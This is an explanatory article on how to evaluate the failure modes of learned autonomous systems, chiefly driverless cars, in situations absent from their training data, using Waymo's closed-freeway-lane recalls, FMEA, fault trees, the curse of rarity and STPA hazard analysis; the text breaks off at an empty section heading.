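# How to evaluate failure modes of autonomous systems in situations absent from their training data

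## What is being evaluated, and what counts as a situation absent from the training data

An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi, drone, uncrewed ship or software agent, acts with little or no human supervision. Many of these systems now depend on a *learned decision-maker*, which chooses actions using parameters fitted to data instead of the engineer-written rules that older machines followed. Evaluating its failure modes means finding out the distinct ways it does the wrong thing, how often each happens, and what harm could follow. This is hardest for situations absent from the training data, because nothing in the fitting process constrained what the system does in them. Driverless cars have the longest public record of such failures.

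*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system's operation into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a driverless car, cameras and laser sensors record the surroundings. Perception software identifies lanes, vehicles and people in the recordings. Planning software predicts where the vehicles and people will move and picks a course, and low-level controllers steer and brake. The learned components are in the "understand" and "decide" stages. Some developers now train a single network to cover most of the process ("end-to-end" learning), which leaves an evaluator with fewer intermediate results to inspect.

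### A closed freeway lane

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is travelling at 65 mph at night in the right-hand lane of a freeway. A road crew closed that lane for repairs an hour ago, but the car's stored map still shows it open. A diagonal row of cones leads traffic to the left, but a truck has knocked one cone away and left a gap wide enough for a car. Temporary tape marks a new lane line half a lane over, and the old paint is still visible beside it. A worker in a high-visibility vest stands beyond the cones, and a police car waits on the shoulder with its lights flashing. The car should slow down and merge left, but it might instead steer through the gap and keep going.

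On 18 May 2026, seven cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing attributes this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Failing to recognise the zone is an error of understanding, while recognising it and driving in anyway to avoid something else is an error of deciding. Someone watching from the roadside could not tell which error had occurred. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone that month, recalled seeing signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California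 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### The terms

A developer first states the conditions under which the system may operate (roads, weather, speeds, tasks), which make up its *operational design domain*. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has a map of Waymo's domain for Northern California, including an extension that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025. Such a map cannot show future lane closures, so a car can encounter a closed lane inside the domain without notice. Narrowing the domain does not reliably keep cars out of closed lanes. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three of Waymo's cars entered closed lanes on 9 November 2026, three days after the company had changed its operating scope to keep them away from freeway closures. Within the domain, an *operating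 mode* is a distinct combination of conditions and task that the system may encounter, such as driving through a closed lane at night.

A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which the system does the wrong thing, such as treating a gap between cones as an open lane. A failure can create a *hazard*, which is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car traveling at 65 mph in a lane where someone is working. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, but every one of them created a hazard. A *triggering condition* is a feature of a situation that sets off a failure even though no part of the system is broken. The missing cone and the old paint may both be triggering conditions.

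Testers run the system in *scenarios*, which describe a sequence of events and its starting conditions. They also need to know how common each scenario is. The *nominal distribution* is the set of frequencies with which situations occur in real operation, and nobody knows it exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares a set of test scenarios with an estimate of the true distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. Sampling at the natural frequencies would produce very few rare situations, such as damaged rows of cones. Testers can instead sample from a *proposal distribution*, a set of frequencies altered to make rare failures appear more often, and then correct the results for the alteration. Many of these tests run in a simulator, and *simulator credibility* is the evidence that their results hold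 for the real system.

A system's *fallback* is what it does when it cannot continue its task safely, such as stopping or handing over to a person. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the developer has dealt with all known failures, including risk from situations nobody has identified. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues want developers to maintain the safety case for as long as the system operates, because the surroundings keep changing after approval.

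### Rare, recombined and unforeseen situations

Companies and commentators tend to call any surprising failure an "edge case". The label does not distinguish between a rare situation of a known kind, a new combination of familiar elements, and a kind of situation nobody had thought of. A test that works for one can miss the others completely.

A flooded road is a rare but known hazard. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they possibly could not cross. Engineers know what differs between floods (depth, width, approach speed, light), so they can vary these systematically and find where the response goes wrong. Waiting for floods to appear in recorded driving is a poor substitute. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares it to studying lottery payouts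 from a million purchased tickets. He cites grand-prize odds of about 1 in 292 million, so only about one such sample in 290 would contain a winner. Severe crashes are also rare per mile and account for much of what matters for safety.

Koopman illustrates recombination with a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any adequate training set contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. If the pole is loose and a construction worker is holding it up, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A system could pass separate tests on signs, poles and people and still get this wrong, so testers have to vary the elements together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) splits driving conditions into five factors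 (scene, season, weather, time of day and nearby agents) and tests driving systems with exactly *k* of them changed from training. There are five ways to change one factor and ten ways to change two, even before choosing a value for each. The order in which familiar events occur adds more combinations. The Straits Times reports that one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which the car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

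Koopman's example of an unforeseen situation is a stop sign that tells drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters, which he has seen at naval air stations. Once he has written it down, any tester can script it, so examples of this category exist only in hindsight. Testers can still measure a system's general reaction to unfamiliar situations in advance: whether it detects that something is unfamiliar, slows down, and reaches its fallback. Human drivers often manage this without understanding what they are looking at. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes meeting his first "traffic break", in which a police car weaves across all lanes of a freeway to hold back the traffic behind it. He had no idea what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind. A Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past one on 6 November 2026, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless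 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Traffic breaks are routine for the highway patrol, so whether a situation counts as unforeseen depends on whose knowledge is being considered.

These categories sort situations by what engineers have thought of. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, makes a related four-way division of scenarios. The categories don't show whether the training data contained a situation. For example, engineers may have listed floods but never recorded one, or they could have recorded a naval-base stop sign among millions of frames without noticing it.

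### Absent by what measure

A situation is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the system's training data by some stated measure. Whether a situation qualifies depends heavily on the measure, and researchers choose very different ones.

*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines out-of-distribution situations by scenario type. Its model was trained on urban streets, intersections and roundabouts, then tested on other scenario types, from separate regions of the map, at speeds of up to 90 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle covers the 96 metres of road ahead included in the model's input in under four seconds. *DRARL* (2025) uses a probability cut-off instead. A model of past driving generates many plausible positions for a vehicle a few frames later, and an estimation method fits a probability distribution to them. If the probability *e* of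 the vehicle's actual position is below the cut-off *e₀*, the moment counts as out of distribution. The researchers choose the cut-off, and a higher one classifies more of the same drive as out of distribution.

Whether the closed lane counts as new depends on the measure. For a model trained only in cities, it is new simply because it is on a freeway. On the five factors of *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, it might not be new, since cones are not a factor and the open lane had the same weather at the same hour. A measure based on positions could rate a car moving smoothly through the work zone as ordinary driving. The claim that "the data did not contain this" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies how the situation is being described.

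The same ambiguity affects *covariate shift*, a standard idea in statistics. Hodge and colleagues define it as a change in the frequencies of the inputs, p(x), while the right answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In the closed lane, if x is only the strip of old paint, the input is familiar but the right answer has changed from keeping to the line to ignoring it. If x is the whole scene, including the cones, the input is unfamiliar but the rule for answering it is the usual one.

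Novelty is also a poor guide to danger. An ice cream truck in January may be missing from the training data, but a car that handles it like any other truck does nothing wrong. Yet a car can fail around something as common on American streets as a school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

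Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate different senses in which an input can be out of distribution. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few images of it. A model can also fail to learn a particular sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. But if the training set contains plenty of images of that sign, the sign is in distribution when measured against the data alone, even though the model fails on it.

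Koopman would drop that last distinction. By his definition, whenever a car with no equipment defect makes a mistake, it has met an edge case, meaning something it was under-trained on. He expects objections, and for evaluation they seem justified. A definition that identifies unfamiliar situations by the failures they cause doesn't help evaluators find failures beforehand. It also treats missing data and unsuccessful learning as the same fault, though they may need different repairs. He is right, though, that how common people find a situation makes no difference to the car. High-visibility vests are common, for example, but a developer that keeps its test fleet away from road works may have recorded hardly any.

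### Which parts of the closed lane were in the data

Cones and flashing police lights were almost certainly in the training data of any company that drives in cities. It is less certain that the data included anyone resembling the worker. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Moved lane lines will have appeared occasionally, though perhaps rarely in places where they conflicted with the stored map. The full combination, with the missing cone, at night and at freeway speed, was probably never recorded. It could still have been synthesised, since *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo produced varied training examples by changing the car's behaviour, the actions of others and the surroundings.

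Absence from the training data becomes a weaker explanation for the real cars' failures over time. By the end of May 2026, Waymo knew of six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs, as well as the seven cars in the Bay Area. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to rank them above other freeway hazards. Infobae nevertheless counts eleven entries into closed lanes since 1 October. By then, closed freeway lanes were a known kind of situation, even if they had not been in the spring. Either the later closures combined familiar elements in ways the new training did not cover, or the training included such examples and the system did not learn enough from them. Determining which would require access to the training data and an agreed description of what counts as the same situation.

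An evaluation that has to cope with all this runs in the following order, with an output at each step:

1. List the hazards: a table of hazards, failure modes and triggering conditions.
2. Test in simulation: results for known scenarios, with evidence of simulator credibility.
3. Generate unseen scenarios: a collection of rare and never-recorded scenarios, including those in which the system fails.
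4. Estimate failure rates: a rate for each failure mode under the nominal distribution.
5. State the confidence in the residual risk: an upper limit, with the assumptions behind it.
6. Test the response to unfamiliar situations: a record of how often the system notices them and completes its fallback.
7. Decide on release and check fixes: a safety case, a decision with conditions, and data from service that can overturn it.

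## Why learned decision-makers are harder to assess than conventional systems

Engineers studied how machines fail long before any machine learned its behaviour from data. Two of their methods, failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis, are still in everyday use. A car's brakes illustrate how these methods work and what must be true of a machine for the results to be trustworthy. Learned decision-makers meet those conditions poorly, and their most serious failures are too rare for ordinary testing to make up the difference.

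### How engineers analyse a brake

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts. A team lists each part and each way it can fail, then traces what the failure does to the neighbouring parts, the whole machine and its user. Slides from Accendo Reliability (2018), a website for reliability engineers, use a bicycle's hand brake as an example. The failure mode is too little friction between the pads and the wheel in heavy rain, and the effect is that the wheel does not slow when the rider pulls the lever. If a failure mode has several effects, the team usually rates the worst one. For a simplified car brake with two hydraulic circuits, the worksheet might begin like this:

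| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the brake | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal linkage | Breaks | No force reaches either circuit | Does not slow |
| Circuit A | Leaks | Only circuit B works | Takes longer to stop |
| Circuit B | Leaks | Only circuit A works | Takes longer to stop |
| Brake fluid | Overheats and boils | Both circuits lose pressure | Does not slow |

Each row covers a single failure, so the worksheet has no place for both circuits leaking on the same trip. *Fault tree analysis* handles such combinations. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top, such as "the car does not slow when the driver presses the pedal", and works backwards to its possible causes. The linkage could break, or the fluid could boil, or circuit A and circuit B could both leak. Any one of the causes joined by "or" is enough, so their probabilities roughly add. Causes joined by "and" must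 all happen together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

Suppose that on any one trip the linkage has a 1 in 10 million chance of breaking, and each of the two circuits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking. If the leaks are independent, both circuits will leak on the same trip about once in 100 million trips. The linkage would account for about nine-tenths of the risk from these failures, and a third circuit would be a waste of money. But if the fluid, which both circuits share, boils once in a million trips, the total risk rises about tenfold and most of it comes from boiling.

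Real analyses take such probabilities from records. *Brake System Safety Analysis* uses the maintenance and repair records of a large leasing fleet to rank brake failures by their probability multiplied by the severity of their effect on vehicle control. *Fault Tolerance Analysis of Alternate Automotive Brake System Designs* (1993) uses fault trees to evaluate alternatives to the brakes then in production.

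Conventional safety assessment assumes that a machine divides into parts that fail separately, that someone can list every way those parts can fail, and that past records give the rate of each failure. It also assumes that a specification defines correct behaviour, so a test can show whether a brake, for example, meets it.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

Engineers can specify in writing what a brake should do. For a learned component, training examples take the place of that written specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The examples are always incomplete, because no developer can collect every camera image paired with every laser scan. Engineers have to assume that an input between two examples will get a response between theirs. In the usual safety process, engineers trace each written requirement to a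 test. With a learned component, the requirements are implicit in the data, as *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes, and a scene that people would consider almost the same as a trained one may get a quite different response.

An evaluator can still write a rule for the whole car, such as "do not drive in a closed lane", and check whether the car follows it. It is much harder to write a rule for the network that determines from camera images whether the lane is closed. Mathematicians can prove narrower properties, for example that a tiny change to the pixels will not change the network's output, but the National Academies report that these proof methods do not scale to large networks.

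Learned systems are also harder to test part by part. A mechanic can take out one brake circuit and test it on a bench, but a neural network's parameters don't have separate jobs. Keeping perception and planning apart helps only partly, because whether a learned detector recognizes an object can depend on what is next to it. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows a detector that missed a person next to a light pole. An FMEA row reading "detector misses pedestrian" would be correct but would leave out the pole, the detail an engineer most needs.

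A brake line has few failure modes, such as leaking, bursting or blocking. A list of failure modes for a learned decision-maker would need an entry for each wrong response in each kind of situation. The National Academies expect systems in open surroundings to keep meeting new objects and vehicles, even inside their operational design domain. Training can also introduce failure modes that no engineer designed. The National Academies describe a system that told bears from dogs by relying on snow in the background. Such a system could misclassify a bear on grass, and nobody reviewing its components would have thought to list that failure. IDA, a US defence research institute, considers it impossible for normal testing to cover every decision context an autonomous system could face.

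Learned systems also have less stable failure rates. The leasing fleet's repair records were useful because brake hoses are much alike. Particular surroundings trigger a learned system's failures, so its failure rate depends on how often those surroundings occur. Moving a car to a city with more road works can raise its failure rate without any change to the car. Koopman (2025) adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience.

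The failures are not independent either, since every car in a fleet may run the same software. The thirteen events behind Waymo's June 2026 recall fell on three dates: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May (Jacobs, *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*). Independent leaks in thirteen brake circuits would be unlikely to cluster like that. A second copy of a network also gives much less protection than a second brake circuit, because both copies are likely to misread the same gap in the cones.

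Investigators can find a broken brake linkage, but a self-driving car may enter a closed lane with its cameras, computer and brakes all working. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists earlier Waymo recalls over pole-like objects and the predicted movement of a towed vehicle, and these also concern behaviour. Conventional software can also fail with nothing broken, but engineers can usually trace the failure to code that contradicts a requirement. A learned network may contain no such code. Rerunning the event may not reproduce the failure, because some planners generate candidate routes at random and choose the best. Koopman and Wagner report that it can take significant effort to "trick" a robot into repeating a behaviour.

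Conventional safety analysis for cars also relies on the driver. ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, rates a hazard partly by how easily a person could bring the car back under control. Koopman and Wagner ask how far that ability can still lower the rating when the only person aboard is a passenger who may be asleep.

### The curse of rarity

Evaluators must learn from testing much of what they cannot learn by analyzing a system's parts, but informative events are rare in testing. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that this rarity, combined with the huge number of variables in driving, is the central obstacle to making learned driving systems safe. The paper estimates that in safety-critical perception, ordinary examples often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one. Existing remedies, such as rebalancing the object classes in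 the training data, usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Sequences of errors are rarer still. Misidentifying an object in one video frame may cause no harm, but several such errors in a row could be dangerous.

Their theorem concerns the training of neural networks, which happens in small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, calculates how to adjust every parameter to improve the result on each example, and averages these adjustments. This average is the *gradient estimate*.

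Suppose one training example in a million shows a safety-critical event and pushes a particular parameter up by 1. Ordinary examples push it up or down by 1 at random, so their effect averages out to zero in the long run. In a batch of a million examples, the useful push totals about 1, while the random pushes typically total about 1,000 in one direction or the other. Setting the ordinary examples' pushes to zero would remove nearly all of this noise without changing the long-run average.

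Liu and Feng prove a general version. They define an event's rarity as *r* = −log₁₀ *p*, where *p* is its share of all examples, so a one-in-a-million event has *r* = 6. An estimate from all the data then has at least 10ʳ times the variance (a measure of spread) of one that uses only the safety-critical examples. At *r* = 6, a developer using all the data would need at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision.

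The proof requires that the pushes from ordinary examples average zero and that the squared pushes are as large, on average, in safety-critical examples as in the data as a whole. Write *Y* for the push from one example, E for an average over all examples, and μ for the true average push. If only the safety-critical examples count, the variance per example is *p*·E(*Y*²) − μ². Because *p* is less than 1, this is no more than *p*·(E(*Y*²) − μ²), which is *p* times the variance with all the data. Since *p* = 10⁻ʳ, the variance falls by a factor of at least 10ʳ.

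Liu and Feng use both conditions to simplify the proof and do not think they must hold strictly in practice. They illustrate the zero-average condition with the special task of training simulated background vehicles to behave dangerously during tests. Ordinary traffic usually contains no information for that task. The condition is less convincing for a network learning to drive. Early in training, the network is still learning to keep its lane from ordinary examples, so their pushes do not cancel. Later they may cancel, but by then the network handles ordinary driving well and the pushes have probably shrunk, which weakens the equal-size condition. The factor of 10ʳ is best treated as an idealised case.

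It is also a comparison between two estimates, so it doesn't by itself show that the noise grows. In the example above, making the event ten times rarer barely changes the noise but cuts the useful push to a tenth. Liu and Feng's claim that the variance grows exponentially assumes that the variance of the rare-only estimate does not shrink exponentially, and in this example it does shrink. The useful push gets harder to find whether or not the noise grows.

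Training only on safety-critical examples requires someone to identify them first. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warns that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses. Even a recording of a crash may contain a long stretch before anything dangerous happens, which may be as uninformative as any other drive.

Sampling test situations at their natural frequencies can also hide rare failures. A system that always fails in a one-in-a-million event, and nowhere else, still scores 99.9999%. The National Academies make a related criticism, that current learning methods achieve a low overall error rate by allowing more mistakes in uncommon cases.

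As a system improves, evidence about its failures becomes scarcer. A car that fails once every 100,000 miles will produce about ten failures in a million miles of testing, and engineers can study each one. If repairs reduce the rate to one failure in 10 million miles, another million miles will probably produce none. But a car that fails five times as often as the repaired one would also have about a 60% chance of completing those million miles without a failure, so testers could easily confuse the two. Liu and Feng point out that a safer system also has fewer safety-critical events from which to learn.

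### The heavy-tail argument

Rare failures are harder to manage when there are many kinds, and Koopman argues that there may be a very large number, each too rare to appear in testing but together responsible for much of the risk. Statisticians call this a *heavy tail*. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, he imagines a billion miles of testing for a car that has one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testers will see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testers will see only about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

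The result is similar with less extreme numbers. If 100,000 kinds of situation each occur once in 10 billion miles, the car meets one of them every 100,000 miles. Testers need about 10 million miles to find the first 100 kinds. Fixing all 100 removes 0.1% of the encounters, so the car goes about 100,100 miles between them. Halving the rate of encounters would take nearly 7 billion miles of testing, even if every fix worked the first time and broke nothing else.

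A closed freeway lane can vary in the size of the gap in the cones, the position of the tape, the brightness of the lighting, the distance to the worker and the speed of the car. Grading each of these five features from one to ten gives 100,000 versions of the same closed lane, and ten such features would give 10 billion. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. In a preprint, Liu and Feng distinguish it from the curse of rarity, in which a developer can have plenty of data but almost none relevant to crashes.

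It is uncertain whether real roads have such a heavy tail. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on his slide, and in his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he argued only that a heavy tail could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. He has since become more pessimistic, and in a later essay on edge cases he expects that developers will probably not solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

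The failures that led to Waymo's recalls seem more frequent than once in 10 billion miles. Tech Brew (2026) observes that many robotaxi mishaps, including the trouble with school buses, involve situations too common to count as edge cases. However, repeated failures are the easiest to notice, so the recalls cannot show how many kinds of one-off failure remain.

Liu and Feng think the main challenge is that safety-critical situations are rare and involve many variables, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. This is persuasive for training, since a network may struggle to learn even a single kind of event if examples of it make up a millionth of the data. But the shape of the tail matters a great deal for planning tests. Koopman's two cases start with the same failure rate, yet a billion miles of testing could remove every failure in one and hardly change the rate in the other.

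### What conventional analysis still does well

A driverless car still has brakes, steering, wiring and power supplies, and FMEA and fault trees work as well as before for these parts. Much of the car's software is also conventional. Koopman and Wagner describe a project that fed autonomous systems mixtures of valid and invalid data and found memory errors, mishandled infinite values and software that failed when its clock ran backwards. They report that such testing commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed, although Wagner's company, Edge Case Research, had a commercial interest in the method. The bugs the project found were unrelated to unfamiliar roads, so an evaluator who concentrated on strange road scenes could overlook them.

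Koopman recommends using traditional software safety methods wherever possible and designing the system so that they can be used. In his "doer/checker" arrangement, learned software (the doer) runs the vehicle, and a simpler, conventionally written program (the checker) intervenes if the vehicle leaves a defined safe region. Engineers can then apply their strictest analysis to the checker. One of his examples is a speed limiter on an unmanned vehicle. On the closed freeway, a checker could easily hold the car to 65 mph. To keep the car out of the closed lane, it would need to know that the lane was closed, which it would learn largely from learned perception. Koopman calls perception a "uniquely difficult assurance challenge".

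Fault trees can also include learned components. An analyst can enter "perception misses the cones" as a cause next to a broken brake linkage and see how much each contributes to the total risk. The probability of missed cones has to come from tests, and a reliable figure is difficult to get. Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, says it searches for edge cases with an internal tool and uses the results to inform its probabilistic risk models. Other methods of hazard analysis suit learned systems better because they start from unsafe behaviour instead of broken parts.

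### Whether better generalisation shrinks the problem

The heavy-tail arithmetic holds only if each kind of situation needs its own fix. A person who understands that cones close a lane can apply this to many arrangements of cones without a separate lesson for each. If a learned system generalised so well that each fix covered 500 kinds of situation, 100 fixes would remove half the encounters instead of 0.1%. Liu and Feng list better generalisation among their possible solutions and note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training. That figure somewhat understates human learning, since a new driver has already spent many years watching people, vehicles and weather. Liu and Feng suggest that large models trained on text and images could supply similar background knowledge, but they caution that such models also produce fabricated information.

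Waymo's overall record gives some support to this argument. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust the Trend Lines* (2025) describes Jonathan Slotkin's analysis of roughly 100 million miles with no human driver. He likened the results to those of a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. Those miles must have included many scenes that did not exactly match a training example, so the cars were clearly generalising to some extent. The record is much weaker evidence about the rarest and worst failures. Liu and Feng estimate in a preprint that a driverless car as safe as a human driver would have one fatal crash in about 100 million miles, so only about one would be expected in a record of this length.

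The evidence from particular failures is less encouraging. Koopman cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct. Developers are still working on rare failures individually, which would be less necessary if they could count on generalisation. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), for example, describes a system that uses semantic reasoning and generative AI to identify such failures and create targeted training.

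The required standard is also high. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data for developers, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable with a standard of 99.9%, but that traditional carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. Getting from 99.9% to 99.997% means eliminating about 97 of every 100 remaining failures. A system that generalises well enough to handle most unfamiliar scenes could still fall well short of the higher figure.

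Evaluators could test generalisation directly. For the closed lane, the developer would keep every example of a damaged row of cones out of the training data and then test the system on damaged rows. If the system handled them well, many of the 100,000 versions of that lane would probably not need separate fixes. Outside evaluators would need the developer's cooperation, since they rarely control the training data.

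## Listing the hazards and the conditions that trigger them

Failure mode and effects analysis begins with a list of parts, which is of little use for a neural network. Analysts of learned systems can instead work backwards from the harm they want to prevent. They state the operational design domain, list the losses and hazards, find the actions that could create each hazard, and then look for the triggering conditions that could lead to those actions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a similar sequence under ISO 21448, from the operational design domain through triggering conditions to concrete tests.

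The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a common method for most of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to her view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that are each working as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and explain how each could happen.

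### From the operational design domain to the hazards

According to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the conditions in an operational design domain can include the vehicle's own speed and sensing ability as well as places, times and weather. For the car approaching the closed lane, the developer might write, "mapped freeways, day and night, up to 65 mph, no snow or standing water, including lanes that crews close without notice". Leaving out the last phrase would give the analysts a reason to skip closures, even though the car could still encounter them.

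A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an injury, a wrecked vehicle or a stranded passenger. For Leveson and Thomas, a hazard has to be something the designers can influence, so the car's position qualifies and the worker's does not. It also shouldn't name a cause. "The camera misses a cone" would steer the analysts towards cameras before they had considered anything else. Three hazards for the example are:

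- **H1:** The car is in a lane closed to traffic.
- **H2:** The car is too close to a person, vehicle or object for its speed.
- **H3:** The car is stopped or crawling in a lane where other traffic is moving fast.

Without H3, a car that stopped dead at the first cone would appear safe. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing about seven to ten hazards, because omissions are harder to notice in a long list. Analysts then turn each hazard into a requirement, such as "the car must stay out of closed lanes", and specify what the car must do if it enters one anyway.

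The same hazard can be trivial or deadly depending on the situation. For example, a vehicle might roll into an empty closed lane at 3 mph or enter an occupied one at 65 mph. ISO 26262 accounts for this with the term *hazardous event*, which *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains as a hazard combined with an operational situation. Analysts can do the same by recording the operating mode beside each hazard.

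### The four kinds of unsafe control action

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the example, the driving software commands the steering and brakes and receives camera images, laser scans, wheel speeds and the stored map. Above it are the company's remote staff, who might be able to stop a car or bar the fleet from a stretch of road. The road crew and police also direct traffic, using cones, signs and hand signals. Drawing this may already reveal a problem, such as the crew having no way to report a closure to the company. The remote staff would then probably learn of it only when a car gets there. An end-to-end network can be a single box in the diagram, so the analysts don't need to understand how it works inside at this stage.

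For every command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could create a hazard:

| Command | Not given | Wrongly given | Wrong timing or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge left | Car goes straight on through the gap in the cones (H1) | Car merges into a vehicle alongside (H2) | Car merges only after passing the first cones (H1) | Car stops merging halfway and straddles the tape (H1, H2) |
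| Brake | Car keeps its speed as it nears the worker (H2) | Car stops in the open lane with fast traffic behind it (H3) | Car brakes too late to stop before the worker (H2) | Car stays stopped in the open lane after the way has cleared (H3) |

Each cell lists one or more failure modes, since a car might also brake too weakly or too hard. Every entry must state the actual circumstances, not what the software detected. "Car goes straight on when its lane is closed" is a proper entry, but "Car goes straight on when it has not detected the cones" gives only one possible cause and leaves out a car that detects the cones and drives in anyway. Waymo's filing on its closed-lane events allowed for both possibilities.

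Analysts also keep an entry even when a safeguard exists. A remote operator might stop the car in time, but Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as a worst-case method, so analysts must consider that the operator might be too late. STPA has no column for likelihood, so failure rates have to come from later steps. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which discusses STPA alongside failure mode and effects analysis for machine learning, notes that STPA does not focus on failures or how probable a risk is.

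Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but this applies only to the table's columns. The analysts still have to think of the commands and the circumstances, and the table looks just as finished if they miss a circumstance such as a police traffic break.

### From unsafe actions to triggering conditions

A controller can act unsafely because it breaks, its way of choosing actions is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its *process model* (its internal picture of what is happening) is wrong. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage on landing, even though nothing is broken. The wheel-speed signal dropped to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system was working, so the software registered that the plane had already stopped.

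Analysts can work through the same explanations for the car that goes straight through the gap:

- Its process model could be wrong because the map shows an open lane, or because the network classified the gap as the lane's entrance.
- Its way of choosing actions could be flawed if it recognised the work zone but ranked avoiding a truck on the left above staying out.
- A remote operator looking at the same outdated map could have told it to proceed.
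- Its computer could have failed.

They also have to consider correct commands that the car does not carry out, such as braking on an oily road.

ISO 21448 has its own terms for this chain of causes. A weakness in the system is a *functional insufficiency*. It may lie in the specification, as when nobody specified how to handle an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. A triggering condition activates the weakness, and hazardous behaviour follows. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstance that causes the mistake is the triggering condition, and the inaccurate perception is the insufficiency. Until someone has established that a condition can have this effect, it is only a *potential* triggering condition. Most entries in a first table will be of that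 sort:

| Hazard | Failure mode | Possible weakness | Potential triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Goes straight on through the gap | Map outweighs camera evidence | Map shows the lane as open and a cone is missing |
| H1 | Merges after the first cones | Detects cones at too short a range | Unlit road at 65 mph |
| H1, H2 | Stops merging halfway | Follows old paint instead of tape | Old and new lane lines both visible |
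| H2 | Brakes too late for the worker | Detects people in bright vests poorly | Worker standing among cones |
| H3 | Stops in the open lane | Treats flashing lights as an order to stop | Police car parked on the shoulder |

If the component is learned, the explanation also has to cover the training data, which may have contained few bright vests. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed 31 papers on adapting STPA to learned systems and found this part of the analysis missing from current practice. It proposes DeepSTPA, which adds data collection and training to the control structure and models the network's functions layer by layer. For the closed lane, adding the data-collection team to the control structure seems more immediately useful than modeling the layers, because an engineer can check how many vests the team recorded.

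### The four areas of ISO 21448

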